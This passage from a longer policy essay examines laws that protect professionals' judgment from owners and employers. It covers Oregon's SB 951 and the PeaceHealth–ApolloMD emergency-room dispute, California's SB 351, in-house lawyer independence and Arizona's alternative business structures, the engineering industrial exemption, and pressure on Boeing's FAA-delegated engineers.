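Figures on where investors own practices don't show a clear pattern either. In *Geographic Variation in Private Equity Penetration Across Select Office-Based Physician Specialties*, which covers six specialties in 2019, private equity practices had the largest shares of doctors in Washington, D.C. (18.2%), Arizona (17.5%), New Jersey (13.6%), Maryland (13.1%), Connecticut (12.6%) and Florida (10.8%). Of these, only D.C. and Florida are on Berkeley Research Group's list of places without a ban.

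The picture is similar for pain specialists in 2023. *Trends in Private Equity Acquisition of Pain Management Practices* reports the highest shares in Virginia, Maryland, Mississippi and Minnesota. Two of these, Virginia and Mississippi, are on the list. The numbers are small, with 21 of 48 doctors in Virginia and 5 of 23 in Mississippi. This rough comparison also leaves out wealth, population and local competition, which could all attract investors. At most, it suggests that a ban doesn't keep investors out, which is unsurprising because every state permits management companies.

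### Why harm doesn't prove that an ownership rule works

The clearest evidence of harm comes from investors' purchases of hospitals and nursing homes, which an ownership rule for medical practices wouldn't have stopped. California bars most hospitals from employing doctors, but an investor can still buy a hospital there and cut its nursing staff.

The rule might also fail in the practices it does cover. Researchers count a practice as purchased when an investor takes it over, even if a friendly physician holds the shares. If prices then rise in a state that bans lay ownership, the ban has failed to prevent the harm. Supporters can reasonably reply that the state should close the loophole, but researchers haven't yet tested the effects of a stricter rule.

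For a stricter rule to help patients, medical practices would also have to end up with better owners. Winegarden argues that restricting management companies will push doctors to work for hospitals. He doesn't test this prediction, but primary care prices suggest what would happen if they did.

*Growth of Private Equity and Hospital Consolidation in Primary Care* covers the prices of 198,097 primary care doctors in 2022. According to Health Capital's *Hospital Acquisitions of Physician Practices Increase Prices*, office visits cost 11% more with hospital-affiliated doctors, and 8% more with doctors in private equity practices, than with independent doctors.

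Suppose an independent practice charges $100 for a visit, a private equity practice $108 and a hospital practice $111, and a new law forces private equity investors out of 100 practices. The average price falls to $100 if all 100 become independent and rises to $111 if they all sell to hospitals. It stays at about $108 if 73 sell to hospitals and 27 become independent.

On these numbers, the law would lower prices unless nearly three-quarters of the practices went to hospitals, so Winegarden's argument holds on price alone only if that many do. The calculation assumes that ownership causes the price differences, which a single-year comparison can't show. It also assumes that no practice closes when its investor leaves.

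### A comparison that could settle it

The best test would follow the same doctors before and after a state changed its rule, and compare them with similar doctors in a state that didn't. Several states have made suitable changes. Berkeley Research Group describes those in Texas, Colorado and Idaho, and Winegarden describes the recent laws in Oregon and California.

| State | Change | Useful comparison |
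|---|---|---|
| Texas | From 2011, hospitals in counties of 50,000 people or fewer could employ doctors | Hospitals in counties just below and just above the limit |
| Colorado | From 2016, many health facilities could employ doctors but not control their judgment | The same hospitals before and after, against hospitals in a state with no change |
| Idaho | In 2016, the medical board stopped disciplining doctors merely for working with unlicensed companies | Practices in Idaho and in a similar state that kept its ban |
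| Oregon | A 2025 law stopped people who work for a management company from owning or running the practices it serves | Practices with management companies in Oregon and in a similar state |
| California | A 2025 law banned private equity interference in clinical decisions without restricting the business structure | Practices in California and Oregon |

Texas offers the neatest comparison, because a county of 49,000 people is probably much like one of 51,000. But some hospitals in counties above the population limit qualify under other exceptions, and few hospitals may be near it. Texas and Colorado also added non-interference rules when they relaxed their bans, so a good result there could mean either that employment is harmless or that the new safeguards worked. Comparing Oregon with California would come closer to separating the effect of an ownership rule from that of a non-interference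 rule, although the two states differ in many other ways and their laws are very recent.

Researchers would also need to know how far each state enforced its rule and which contracts the practices had signed. Otherwise they might conclude that the doctrine doesn't work when nobody had enforced it. They should also track who doctors work for after a change in the law, since a practice that sells to a hospital hasn't regained its independence.

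Deaths and complications would be hard to use as the main measure. Kannan and colleagues used more than 660,000 stays at purchased hospitals to detect a change of about five complications per 10,000. A state as small as Idaho would take many years to produce that much data. Decisions about referrals, scans and appointment lengths are far more common, and they are also the ones an employer is most likely to pressure a doctor over.

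## Can the law reach control exercised by contract?

Since 1997 Oregon has required licensed physicians to own a majority of any corporation that practises medicine, except for hospitals and some rural clinics. A friendly physician satisfies that rule on paper. A staff summary for the Oregon Legislature acknowledged this problem, citing *A Doctrine in Name Only*.

In June 2025, Oregon enacted Senate Bill 951, which added a test of who actually makes a practice's decisions. The legislature amended the law later that month through *House Bill 3410* (2025).

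### The de facto control test

A management company in Oregon may not exercise de facto control over a practice's "administrative, business or clinical operations" in a way that affects clinical decisions or the nature or quality of care. De facto control includes having the final say over any of the following:

- hiring and firing clinicians, or setting their schedules, pay or other terms of employment
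- clinical staffing levels, or how long a clinician may see a patient
- diagnostic codes
- clinical standards or policies
- policies on billing and collection
- advertising the practice's services under the name of a company that isn't a medical practice
- prices for clinicians' services
- contracts with insurers and other outsiders

Several of these look like ordinary business decisions. By including them, Oregon came close to the Painless Parker majority's view that business and professional decisions can't be separated.

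The company may still help with all of them. It can run the payroll, draft a budget and calculate what shorter visits would earn, as long as the practice makes the final decision. *An Update on the Implementation and Implications of Oregon's New CPOM Laws* (Elliott, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes most of the list as fairly standard. The exception is contracts with outsiders, because most management companies give practices some help negotiating with insurers.

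It is unclear how much a plaintiff has to prove. The ban covers control that "affects" clinical decisions or care, but the statute lists final authority over pay or prices as an example of such control. A judge could decide that a company breaks the law simply by setting doctors' pay, or could require evidence that the pay scheme changed how doctors treated patients. The first reading is better, because the listed examples would add little if plaintiffs still had to prove an effect on care.

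Software could raise a similar dispute. Management companies often supply a technology platform along with their other services, according to Hooper Lundy's *Oregon Imposes Major Restrictions on PC-MSO Models (SB 951)* (2025). The section on de facto control doesn't mention software. The company probably hasn't made the decision if a program suggests a diagnostic code that the doctor can freely reject, but it seems to be setting clinical standards if it chose the program's treatment rules and the practice can't change them.

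### Dr Lee in Oregon

Oregon law would better protect Dr Lee, the hypothetical practice owner who lost her shares after refusing twelve-minute visits. The company could not set the length of visits and would have trouble replacing her.

Oregon allows share transfer agreements on limited grounds, including the owner's death or disability, the loss of a medical licence, an indictment for certain crimes, and a breach of the management contract by the practice or the owner. The original bill, the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 951* (2025), would also have allowed a transfer whenever the management contract ended. The final law leaves out that ground, which the company used against Dr Lee.

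The company could still use the breach ground against Dr Lee. A contract can't validly oblige her to follow the company's timetable, because the law voids any term that authorises a forbidden act. But a contract might oblige the practice to meet a revenue target. If the practice missed the target because her visits were too long, the company could call that a breach and demand her shares.

| What the company does | Position under Oregon's rules for management companies |
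|---|---|
| Imposes twelve-minute visits | Forbidden |
| Ends the management contract and takes her shares | The transfer clause is void |
| Takes her shares because the practice missed a revenue target | Unclear |
| Calls in its $2 million loan | No specific restriction |
| Raises its management fee to absorb the practice's profit | No specific limit |
| Keeps the premises and equipment when she leaves | Allowed if it acquired them in a fair deal with a willing seller |

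A company can therefore still use debt, fees and property to put pressure on an owner. California's settlement with Aspen Dental covered both fees and property, and it restricted any fee based on revenue or profit, according to *Oregon and California put corporate medicine to the test* (2026), an article from the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns on private equity.

### Dual roles

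A management company and its shareholders, directors, officers, employees and contractors may not together own a majority of a practice the company serves. This rule prohibits the common arrangement in which one of the company's executives owns every practice on paper.

SB 951 originally also banned people from taking pay from a management company to run a practice it served. HB 3410 removed that ban, and Epstein Becker Green's *Oregon SB 951 Regulating the Corporate Practice of Medicine* described the change while the bill was pending. An employee of the management company who doesn't own the practice might therefore be able to manage it, but the ban on de facto control would still apply, since it covers the company's staff as well as the company.

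Some doctors can keep a stake in both the practice and the management company. One exemption covers clinicians who own no more than 10% of the practice and receive market pay for their medical work. Another applies when the practice owns a majority of the management company, since the doctors then control the company.

### Noncompete and gag clauses

Oregon now voids most noncompete clauses that restrict the practice of medicine or nursing, including those signed before the law passed. A clause can still bind a clinician who owns at least 1.5% of the business or does no clinical work. A practice can also enforce one for up to three years after hiring, or five in areas short of health workers, if it has spent the equivalent of 20% of the clinician's salary on recruitment, training or similar costs.

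The law also voids agreements that stop clinicians from disclosing a management company's policies or criticising it, and it gives clinicians employed by hospitals the same protection. But such agreements become enforceable once the clinician leaves or loses the job, except against good-faith reports of lawbreaking to a hospital or government authority. A doctor could criticise the company's staffing in a newspaper while working there, then be sued for repeating the criticism after being dismissed.

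### Exemptions and dates

Management companies that serve only hospitals or hospital-affiliated clinics are exempt from the ownership and control rules. So are those that serve only nursing homes, certain behavioural health providers or several smaller kinds of organisation. Telemedicine companies without a clinic in Oregon are exempt from the ban on majority ownership but not from the ban on de facto control.

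The hospital exemption is the hardest to defend, because hospitals can put the same pressure on doctors as investors can, and they employ far more doctors. Voiding noncompete clauses makes it easier for a hospital doctor to leave, but the de facto control rules don't help that doctor refuse an order.

Elliott and colleagues point out that the law also leaves out dentists and optometrists. Optometry was the profession that Oregon's judges set out to protect in the 1947 decision that began the state's doctrine.

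The control rules took effect on January 1, 2026 for companies and practices formed in Oregon on or after June 9, 2025. Older ones have until January 1, 2029 to comply, so most of the arrangements the law was written to change can continue for now. The first big dispute concerned a practice only weeks old.

### Eugene Emergency Physicians v. PeaceHealth

PeaceHealth, a nonprofit hospital system, had relied on Eugene Emergency Physicians for 35 years to staff emergency departments in Lane County, Oregon. The group is a local, physician-owned practice of about 41 doctors and physician assistants. In late 2025 PeaceHealth invited bids for the work. On February 3, 2026, it told the group it would give the contract to ApolloMD, a for-profit company based in Atlanta.

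ApolloMD could not itself practise medicine in Oregon. Within days, a new company called Lane Emergency Physicians existed, with its main office in Atlanta, like ApolloMD's. OPB's *PeaceHealth emergency room deal will test new Oregon law* (2026) reported that the sole owner of Lane Emergency Physicians was Johne Philip Chapman, an emergency physician from the Chicago area who was still waiting for an Oregon medical licence.

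Three state legislators asked how this complied with SB 951. ApolloMD replied in *Your February 24, 2026 Letter Regarding SB 951 Compliance* (2026) that it was a management company supporting a physician-owned practice. It promised that all clinical judgment would stay with the practice and denied any role in governing the practice. If that was true, the arrangement might have been lawful. But the legislators had also asked for the agreements between the companies, and ApolloMD said it was still finalising them.

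The local group sued in March, along with one of its doctors, Dan McGee, and the mother of a former patient. Eugene Emergency Physicians' *Complaint* (2026) asked a state court to declare the arrangement illegal, temporarily keep the group in place and dissolve Lane Emergency Physicians. PeaceHealth moved the case to federal court. Hayden Rooke-Ley, one of the group's lawyers, co-wrote the research that Oregon's legislative staff had cited.

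The group built much of its case from its opponents' public statements, which it matched to the powers in the statute. According to Eugene Emergency Physicians' *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), PeaceHealth had announced that it was choosing ApolloMD and praised ApolloMD's programmes for monitoring clinicians against quality measures. ApolloMD was advertising for doctors in its own name, and Lane Emergency Physicians did not exist when PeaceHealth made its choice. This was good evidence that ApolloMD had won the contract, but weaker evidence that it would have the final say over clinical standards or hiring, since a management company may lawfully find recruits for a practice that then decides whom to employ.

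PeaceHealth and ApolloMD denied breaking the law. According to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *PeaceHealth ER contract fight tests Oregon's corporate medicine law in court* (2026), they argued that the group had not shown that anyone was "currently exercising" de facto control, and that it was objecting to a business model a future provider might adopt. They called the group a "disappointed bidder" that had finished last of the six bidders, but the scores remained sealed.

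They also argued in a *Joint Status Report* (2026) that the plaintiffs had no right to sue under the statute. This objection had some merit. Oregon lets a clinician or practice sue a management company it has a contract with if a violation has caused it to lose money or property. A successful plaintiff can recover damages, including punitive damages, and legal fees. But Eugene Emergency Physicians had no contract with ApolloMD, and it sought a declaration and an injunction instead of damages. Elliott and colleagues say the attorney general can also enforce the law, though the section on management companies provides only for private lawsuits.

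### Four days of testimony

Judge Mustafa Kasubhai heard nearly 30 hours of testimony and argument between April 27 and May 4. PeaceHealth's chief medical officer for Oregon recalled that ApolloMD had a "playbook" for running emergency departments. *Federal judge in Eugene says ApolloMD officials were dishonest under oath* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the judge took this as a sign that ApolloMD would control the doctors, because a company that supplies the playbook acts as the coach. That inference goes a little far, since Oregon lets management companies give advice.

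The lack of written contracts between ApolloMD and Lane Emergency Physicians was more damaging. The judge said this had let ApolloMD conceal its control of the practice, and he called the arrangement "a handshake and a wink". He also accused Chapman and ApolloMD's chief executive, Yogin Patel, of lying under oath. Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *PeaceHealth ER case shows that Oregon's new medical law has teeth* (2026) reports that both men had often said they didn't know how the companies' ownership or operations worked. According to the bid documents, Chapman had worked for ApolloMD since 2023.

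The missing contracts also show a weakness in the statute, which defines a management services organization as an entity that provides services "under a written agreement". On a literal reading, a company could avoid the rules by putting nothing in writing. The judge was plainly unwilling to reward that, but a legislature copying Oregon's law should remove the word "written".

On May 6, before closing arguments, PeaceHealth and the local group told the judge they had reached an agreement. He read it aloud for the record and insisted that his earlier remarks were "real and concrete" findings. He added that a management company could work lawfully in Oregon, but that ApolloMD had not.

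The final contract runs for three years and covers two hospitals, in Springfield and Cottage Grove. Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Eugene Emergency Physicians drops lawsuit against PeaceHealth, signs 3-year contract* (2026) reports that the parties also plan a public dashboard of waiting times. The *Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026), filed on May 20, ended the case permanently, with each side paying its own costs.

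### Why PeaceHealth changed its mind

Ben Bowman, the legislator who drafted SB 951, said that "Oregon's law worked". The American Economic Liberties Project's *Oregon Lawsuit Validates State Law Targeting Corporate Control of Medicine* (2026) made the same claim, but Rooke-Ley, the plaintiffs' lawyer, is a senior fellow at that organization.

The timing supports them, because PeaceHealth settled two days after the judge's harshest remarks. But PeaceHealth was under plenty of other pressure. All 41 of the group's clinicians had refused to work for ApolloMD for at least 90 days, and more than 6,800 people had signed a petition supporting them. The governor and the speaker of the state House had met PeaceHealth's chief executive and asked for progress by May 8 (Eckert, 2026, *With ApolloMD out, PeaceHealth changes its plan, signals a reunion*). The lawsuit probably mattered most because it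 took testimony under oath to establish that the contracts legislators had been requesting since February didn't exist.

The settlement leaves the main legal questions open, including how to prove de facto control and whether a rival practice can sue. No appeals court will decide them in this case, and the trial judge's oral findings don't bind other courts.

The most direct allegation of interference in the dispute was against Jim McGovern, who ran PeaceHealth's Oregon hospitals. He went on administrative leave in April amid allegations that he had tried to dictate patient care against clinicians' judgment. The group's doctors had raised concerns about him before PeaceHealth invited bids. SB 951's ban on de facto control is aimed at management companies, so it would probably not have applied to him. PeaceHealth could have avoided the dispute over ApolloMD by employing emergency doctors directly,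 as it does at its hospital in Florence.

### California and other states

California's Senate Bill 351, also in force since January 2026, bans many of the same kinds of control. Private equity groups and hedge funds may not interfere with the professional judgment of doctors or dentists. They also may not control hiring and firing, clinical staffing, coding and billing, contracts with insurers, or the choice of medical equipment and supplies.

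The two laws differ mainly in whom they cover. Oregon's applies to a management company no matter who owns it, even an insurer or a retailer. California's depends on the type of investor, although the state's older doctrine still applies to everyone else. That difference could have mattered a great deal in Eugene, because ApolloMD's leaders own an investment company called ValorBridge, which ApolloMD says is not one of its investors. Under a law limited to private equity, the parties might have spent the hearing arguing about who owned ApolloMD instead of who would run the emergency departments.

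Unlike Oregon's law, California's SB 351 protects dentists. California also passed Assembly Bill 1415, which requires management companies, private equity groups and hedge funds to notify a state office of major health care transactions. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project wants states to go further and make companies disclose management contracts, succession rights and pay formulas before a deal takes effect. The Eugene case supports this proposal, because a regulator who had asked for the contracts in advance would have learned that none existed.

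Vermont has a 2026 statute on interference by investors, but other states have moved more slowly. Washington has considered a bill on the ownership and governance of medical practices, and a New Mexico bill proposed a broader ban on interference by health care entities. A rule that applied to hospitals as well as investors would deal with the biggest gap in Oregon's law.

### Objections to the reforms

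Some practices need money that only an investor will provide. The American Economic Liberties Project, which supports Oregon's law, SB 951, accepts that limited access to capital pushes doctors out of independent practice. The law could make this worse in one respect, because it bars a management company from financing the purchase of a majority of a practice's shares. A young doctor who wants to buy out a retiring owner has to find a bank or another lender.

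Supporters can reply that investors may still buy or lease a practice's equipment and buildings at a fair price. That brings in money, but it also gives the investor the kind of leverage that made it hard for Dr Lee to refuse. A state can't easily remove that leverage without discouraging some investment, and it is too early to measure how much Oregon has lost. In *Oregon Legislature Passes House Bill 3410, Signaling Limited Relief for Investors* (2025), Debevoise expected the amendments to give management companies some flexibility while keeping strict limits on future deals.

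The rules might also make it harder for patients to get care. Annual emergency visits at PeaceHealth's Springfield hospital were heading from about 55,000 to more than 80,000, and PeaceHealth said ApolloMD had experience with busy departments. But the planned switch to ApolloMD also threatened access, because the existing clinicians would not work for the company. A rural hospital with no local group to fall back on would have a harder choice.

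Such a hospital could employ the doctors itself. Winegarden predicts that these laws will push doctors into hospital jobs, which is most plausible in a state that exempts hospitals. Patients and insurers might then pay slightly more, judging by the comparison of primary care prices.

A competitor can also use the law to protect its own business. Eugene Emergency Physicians kept a contract that PeaceHealth had wanted to give to someone else. According to the defendants, the group had finished last in the bidding. The planned dashboard suggests that waiting times were a genuine concern. But SB 951 did not require PeaceHealth to keep the group. PeaceHealth could have chosen another bidder whose doctors controlled their own practice.

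Compliance will cost money too. Elliott and colleagues count four sets of obligations and warn that no exemption removes all of them. They advise companies to review their ownership, contracts and governance, and note that regulators have published little detailed guidance. Large management companies can afford lawyers more easily than a three-doctor practice can. Existing practices have until 2029 to adapt, and the state could reduce their costs by publishing a model management contract that it considers lawful.

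## How is the judgment of employed lawyers and engineers protected?

The medical doctrine deals mainly with lay owners who sell a doctor's services to patients. An engineer who judges whether an employer's own product is safe is in a different position, because the employer doesn't sell that judgment. Company lawyers and factory engineers have long been in this position, and so have some experts whose job is to check the company that pays them.

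### Why companies may employ lawyers

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, a template for state ethics rules, is the legal profession's closest equivalent to the corporate practice doctrine. It continues the ban that New York's judges enforced in 1910. Kansas's version, *Rule 5.4*, forbids lawyers to practise in a for-profit firm if a non-lawyer owns any interest in it, serves as a director or officer, or has the right to control a lawyer's professional judgment. The exception is that a dead lawyer's estate may keep the lawyer's interest for a reasonable time.

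Another paragraph of the rule forbids interference. In the D.C. Bar's version, a lawyer may not take direction from a person who "recommends, employs, or pays the lawyer to render legal services for another". For example, an insurer that hires a lawyer to defend a policyholder can't order the lawyer to put the insurer's savings ahead of the defence.

The word "another" explains why a manufacturer can have its own legal department. The manufacturer is the client of the staff lawyer who reviews its contracts, and clients are entitled to decide what they want. The ownership ban doesn't apply either, because the department doesn't sell legal services to the public. If the manufacturer sold its lawyers' services to customers, it would be doing what New York stopped the Co-operative Law Company from doing.

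This reasoning works well for a contract dispute, where bad advice mostly harms the company itself, but less well for a decision that could injure people outside the company, such as releasing an unsafe AI system.

Company lawyers have some independence from their managers. Under Model Rule 1.13 the client is the organisation, so a lawyer who learns of serious lawbreaking usually has to report it to more senior people, and to the board if necessary. Model Rule 2.1 also requires lawyers to exercise independent professional judgment. *Lawyer Independence* (2010) reports that nearly every state has adopted that rule, but that courts have offered little guidance on it. It says a reader of the cases might think independence "more a lost ideal than a legal requirement".

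A duty to object doesn't necessarily protect the lawyer who objects. Roger Balla was the in-house lawyer at Gambro, which sold kidney dialysis equipment in Illinois. In 1985 he told the company's president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of dialysers that did not meet federal standards. Gambro dismissed him, and he then reported the dialysers to the FDA, which seized them.

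The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Balla v. Gambro* (1991) that a fired in-house lawyer could not sue for retaliatory dismissal. The majority reasoned that ethics rules already obliged him to reveal a threat of death or serious injury, so the public did not need a lawsuit to protect it. It also feared that employers would be less frank with lawyers who might later sue them. The first argument is weak, because a lawyer who expects to lose a job without compensation has a strong reason to stay quiet, whatever the ethics rules require. California's Supreme Court allowed some claims of this kind in 1994, if the lawyer could prove them without revealing the client's secrets.

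### What happened when Arizona let investors in

Arizona dropped Rule 5.4 in 2021 and began licensing "alternative business structures", firms in which non-lawyers can own a stake or have a say in decisions. Utah started a similar experiment. *Alternative Business Structures in the U.S.* (2025), from IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, counts more than 100 such entities in the two states. The accounting firm KPMG later received an Arizona licence, according to *Nonlawyer-Owned Firms Fill Consumer Justice Gaps Left by Big Law* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion article by the head of another licensed firm.

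An applicant must declare which of the programme's public goals it will advance. The state's Committee on Alternative Business Structures reviews applications and met 11 times in 2024, according to its *ABS Committee Annual Report to Supreme Court for 2024* (2025).

Supporters think the early results justify loosening the rule nationally. The Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers' *Future of Lawyering Subcommittee's Report* (2024) argued that lawyers can stay independent when non-lawyers are involved. In June 2025 researchers at Stanford Law School reported "remarkably little evidence of consumer harm" from the reforms in Arizona and Utah.

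Eight months later, the Arizona Republic reported considerable harm to consumers. LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) describes the articles by the journalist Laura Gersony, who found that the programme had in many cases attracted profit-focused investors whose firms drew complaints from consumers across the country.

The Stanford researchers relied mainly on formal complaints to regulators, while Gersony interviewed clients, read court records and examined how the firms did business. Formal complaints miss clients who don't know that their lawyer served them badly or don't know where to complain. Gersony's reporting can show that harm occurred, but not how often, or whether it is more common at these firms than at firms that lawyers own.

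Neither approach directly tests whether lay owners change the advice that lawyers give. Clients can complain about misleading advertising or slow work even when no investor has put pressure on a lawyer. In March 2026 the policy-making body for Arizona's courts voted to require the firms to provide legal services themselves, not just refer clients elsewhere, and to serve at least some people in Arizona, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). The vote suggests that state officials were worried about referrals and out-of-state business rather than owners' influence on legal advice.

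Other states have acted without waiting for better evidence. California has banned its lawyers until 2030 from sharing fees with out-of-state firms of this kind. The Washington Times (2026) reports that an ethics body in Texas reached a similar conclusion about working with them, and that bills to keep them out were advancing in Colorado and Illinois.

### Engineering firms and the industrial exemption

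Some states have ownership rules for firms that sell engineering services to the public. New York generally requires licensed design professionals to own more than 75% of a corporation formed for that purpose. California requires only that a licensed engineer be an owner, partner or officer in charge of the engineering work, so lay investors can own most of the firm.

These rules apply to a consulting firm that designs a bridge for a city, but not to a company that designs its own washing machines or jet engines. Such a company falls under the industrial exemption, a provision of state engineering law that lets a company's own engineers work on its products without a licence. California's exemption covers manufacturing, mining, utility and "research and development" companies, but not their civil engineering.

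Wyoming passed the first engineering licence law in 1907, after unqualified people had submitted poor maps and plans with claims to water. Every other state eventually followed. The laws mainly targeted engineers who sold their services directly to the public, since a small town hiring someone to design a water system can't easily tell whether that person is competent. Manufacturers, railroads and utilities objected to licensing their employees, arguing that they could judge their own engineers and already had to pay for accidents their products caused. Exempting those employees removed powerful opposition to the licensing bills.

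The exemption came to cover most of the profession as large companies hired more engineers. By common estimates, only about one in five American engineers holds a licence.

The manufacturers had a reasonable case. A general engineering exam reveals little about whether someone can design a turbine blade, and the company has strong financial reasons to avoid a disaster. But the company pays for an accident only after it happens, and by then the manager who wanted to meet a deadline may have left.

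Massachusetts narrowed its exemption within months of a gas disaster in 2018. That September, a contractor for Columbia Gas was replacing old pipes near Lawrence, under plans that did not account for pressure sensors on the pipe being retired. When the sensors detected falling pressure in that pipe, the system pushed far too much gas into people's homes. The explosions and fires killed one person and injured more than 20. The National Transportation Safety Board found that no licensed engineer had approved the plans, because state law did not require it for a utility. A licensed engineer might have missed the sensors too, but would have been personally responsible for checking.

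The exemption also weakens an engineer's position in a dispute with their employer. An unlicensed engineer who refuses to approve a dangerous design may be unable to cite the legal duty to protect the public that a licensed engineer has. Grace Pierce had a similar difficulty in her case against Ortho Pharmaceutical.

Paul Lorenz, an engineer at Martin Marietta, relied on a different law, which makes it a crime to make false statements to a federal agency. He said the company had dismissed him in 1975 for refusing to mislead NASA about problems with work under a NASA contract. The Colorado Supreme Court let him pursue the claim because of that law, but not until 1992, 17 years after his dismissal. An engineer whose employer sold only to private customers could not have used the same statute.

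A code of ethics might fill the gap, but a California case that raised the question settled before the court could decide it. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system dismissed three engineers after they took their worries about its automatic train controls to a member of its board. Later that year a train failed to stop at Fremont station and ran off the end of the track. In the case that followed the dismissals, an engineers' association told the court that employers implicitly agree to let engineers follow their professional code.

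### Experts who check their own employer

Some laws protect salaried experts without requiring the employer to give up ownership. They differ in who chooses the expert and whether the expert can stop the employer from going ahead.

| | Who appoints the expert | Who can remove the expert | Can the expert block a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineer acting for the aviation regulator | Boeing selects, the regulator approves | The regulator can withdraw approval at any time, and the approval law sets no specific limit on removal by Boeing | Yes, by refusing an approval that the aircraft needs |
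| German company doctor or safety engineer | Employer, with the works council's consent | Employer, with the works council's consent | No |
| European data protection officer | Employer | Employer, but not for doing the job | No |

### Boeing's certifying engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, doesn't have enough staff to review every new Boeing design, so it lets Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf through an organization designation authorization (ODA). More than 1,000 people belong to Boeing's ODA unit, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. They approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. While they do this, they are legally separate from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing still pays them.

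Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, a republished Seattle Times article, reports that Boeing engineers had failed to flag fatal flaws in their safety assessments, and that details of changes to the flight controls were largely hidden from the FAA. Protecting experts' independence is of limited use when they lack the facts or misjudge them.

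Congress tightened the system in December 2020. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, Boeing still selects new members of the unit, but since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each one. The FAA has 30 days to decide and can't hand the decision back to the company. It can also withdraw its approval at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. The member can appeal within the agency but not to a court.

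A manager who dislikes a member's decisions therefore can't simply appoint a friendlier replacement, as the management company did with Dr Lee's practice. But the FAA's veto covers only appointments, so the approval law doesn't stop Boeing from moving a difficult member to other work.

### What counts as interference

The same reform made it unlawful for a supervisor at a large aircraft manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) defines interference in two ways.

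One kind of prohibited conduct is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would conclude was meant to influence the member improperly. A manager who shouted at an engineer to sign a form or look for another job would almost certainly be breaking the law, but one who said nothing and gave the engineer a low rating six months later might not be.

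The definition also covers giving a member duties that conflict with the work for the FAA, even if no one threatens the member. A whistleblower named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee about having to test engines for the FAA while also preparing General Electric's engines to pass the same tests. This part of the definition resembles Oregon's approach to medical practices because an investigator can identify the conflict from job descriptions without proving intent.

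The ban makes only supervisors personally liable, which leaves a gap when pressure comes from colleagues, though the FAA can use its other powers against the company. One Boeing employee told the FAA in 2021 that pressure came "all the time from design engineering", according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Employees' Safety Independence Under Scrutiny by U.S. FAA* (2021). In the comments the FAA quoted, no one alleged a breach of safety rules.

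Members must report interference to an office within Boeing, which investigates and then sends the FAA the complaint and its findings. The FAA therefore learns of every complaint that Boeing handles properly, whereas a medical board depends on a friendly physician to come forward. But the first account of what happened is written by Boeing, the company under suspicion.

### Surveys of pressure at Boeing

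| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Boeing, 2016 | About a third of unit members were concerned about interference |
| Boeing, 2019 | 44% reported undue pressure from management, and 37% were concerned about retaliation |
| FAA, May to July 2021 | 35% described conditions that did not support their independence |
| Boeing, spring 2022 | Just under 14% perceived interference, and 24% were concerned about retaliation |

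The 2016 figure comes from Stars and Stripes (2021) and the later ones from AviationPros. The fall from 44% to 14% followed both the new law and a reorganisation at Boeing, but the surveys may not have asked the same question. Nobody can separate the effect of the law from the effect of two crashes and the scrutiny that followed.

The FAA's survey is weak evidence of a trend. It covered only 32 of about 1,400 employees, according to American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing's Safety Oversight*, so the 35% it reported represents about 11 people.

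The 2022 survey was much larger. Boeing hired Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, to design and run it. He sent it to just over 1,000 engineers and 71% replied, so roughly 100 people perceived interference and 170 (24%) worried about retaliation. Soltes pointed out that about 20% of employees at any large multinational report fearing retaliation, and that most of those who perceived interference gave examples from the past. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called the 24% figure "a terrible result".

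Dostert has the stronger point, because an ordinary level of fear is a poor standard for people whose job is to refuse their employer's requests when an aircraft isn't safe. Only 49% of the engineers thought interference had eased, and 45% saw no change.

### Fines and other penalties

The FAA could punish Boeing for undue pressure even before the 2020 law. In August 2020 it proposed two penalties totalling $1.25 million, alleging among other things that managers had interfered with unit members in South Carolina (FAA (2020)). Boeing agreed in February 2021 to pay $1,217,854. The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2021) shows that the agency deducted $33,333 because it had re-examined the evidence and decided not to pursue an allegation that a manager had faced retaliation for reporting undue pressure. Retaliation may be as hard for a federal regulator to prove as for a dismissed doctor.

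The next case arose after the ban took effect. In September 2025 the agency proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to FAA (2025), a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The announcement did not call the employee a supervisor, and the proposed fines were against the company.

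Most of the other violations concerned quality control, and some related to the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024. The FAA did not set a separate fine for the pressure. Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but this became public only in September, according to *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led an investigation of the company, had already called the fine inadequate and said Boeing could absorb it as a cost of doing business.

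He was right about the size of the fine, which equals roughly 25 minutes of Boeing's sales, based on its 2024 revenue of about $66.5 billion. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, so only Congress could have allowed a much larger fine.

The FAA can impose a stronger sanction by restricting or ending Boeing's right to certify its own aircraft. In 2022 it renewed that right for three years instead of the usual five and asked Boeing to prevent pressure on unit members, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. Losing the right could delay deliveries and cost Boeing far more than $3 million. But the FAA relies on Boeing's staff for work it can't do itself, so it would be hard to keep such a sanction in place for long.

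### Winning the argument and losing the pay rise

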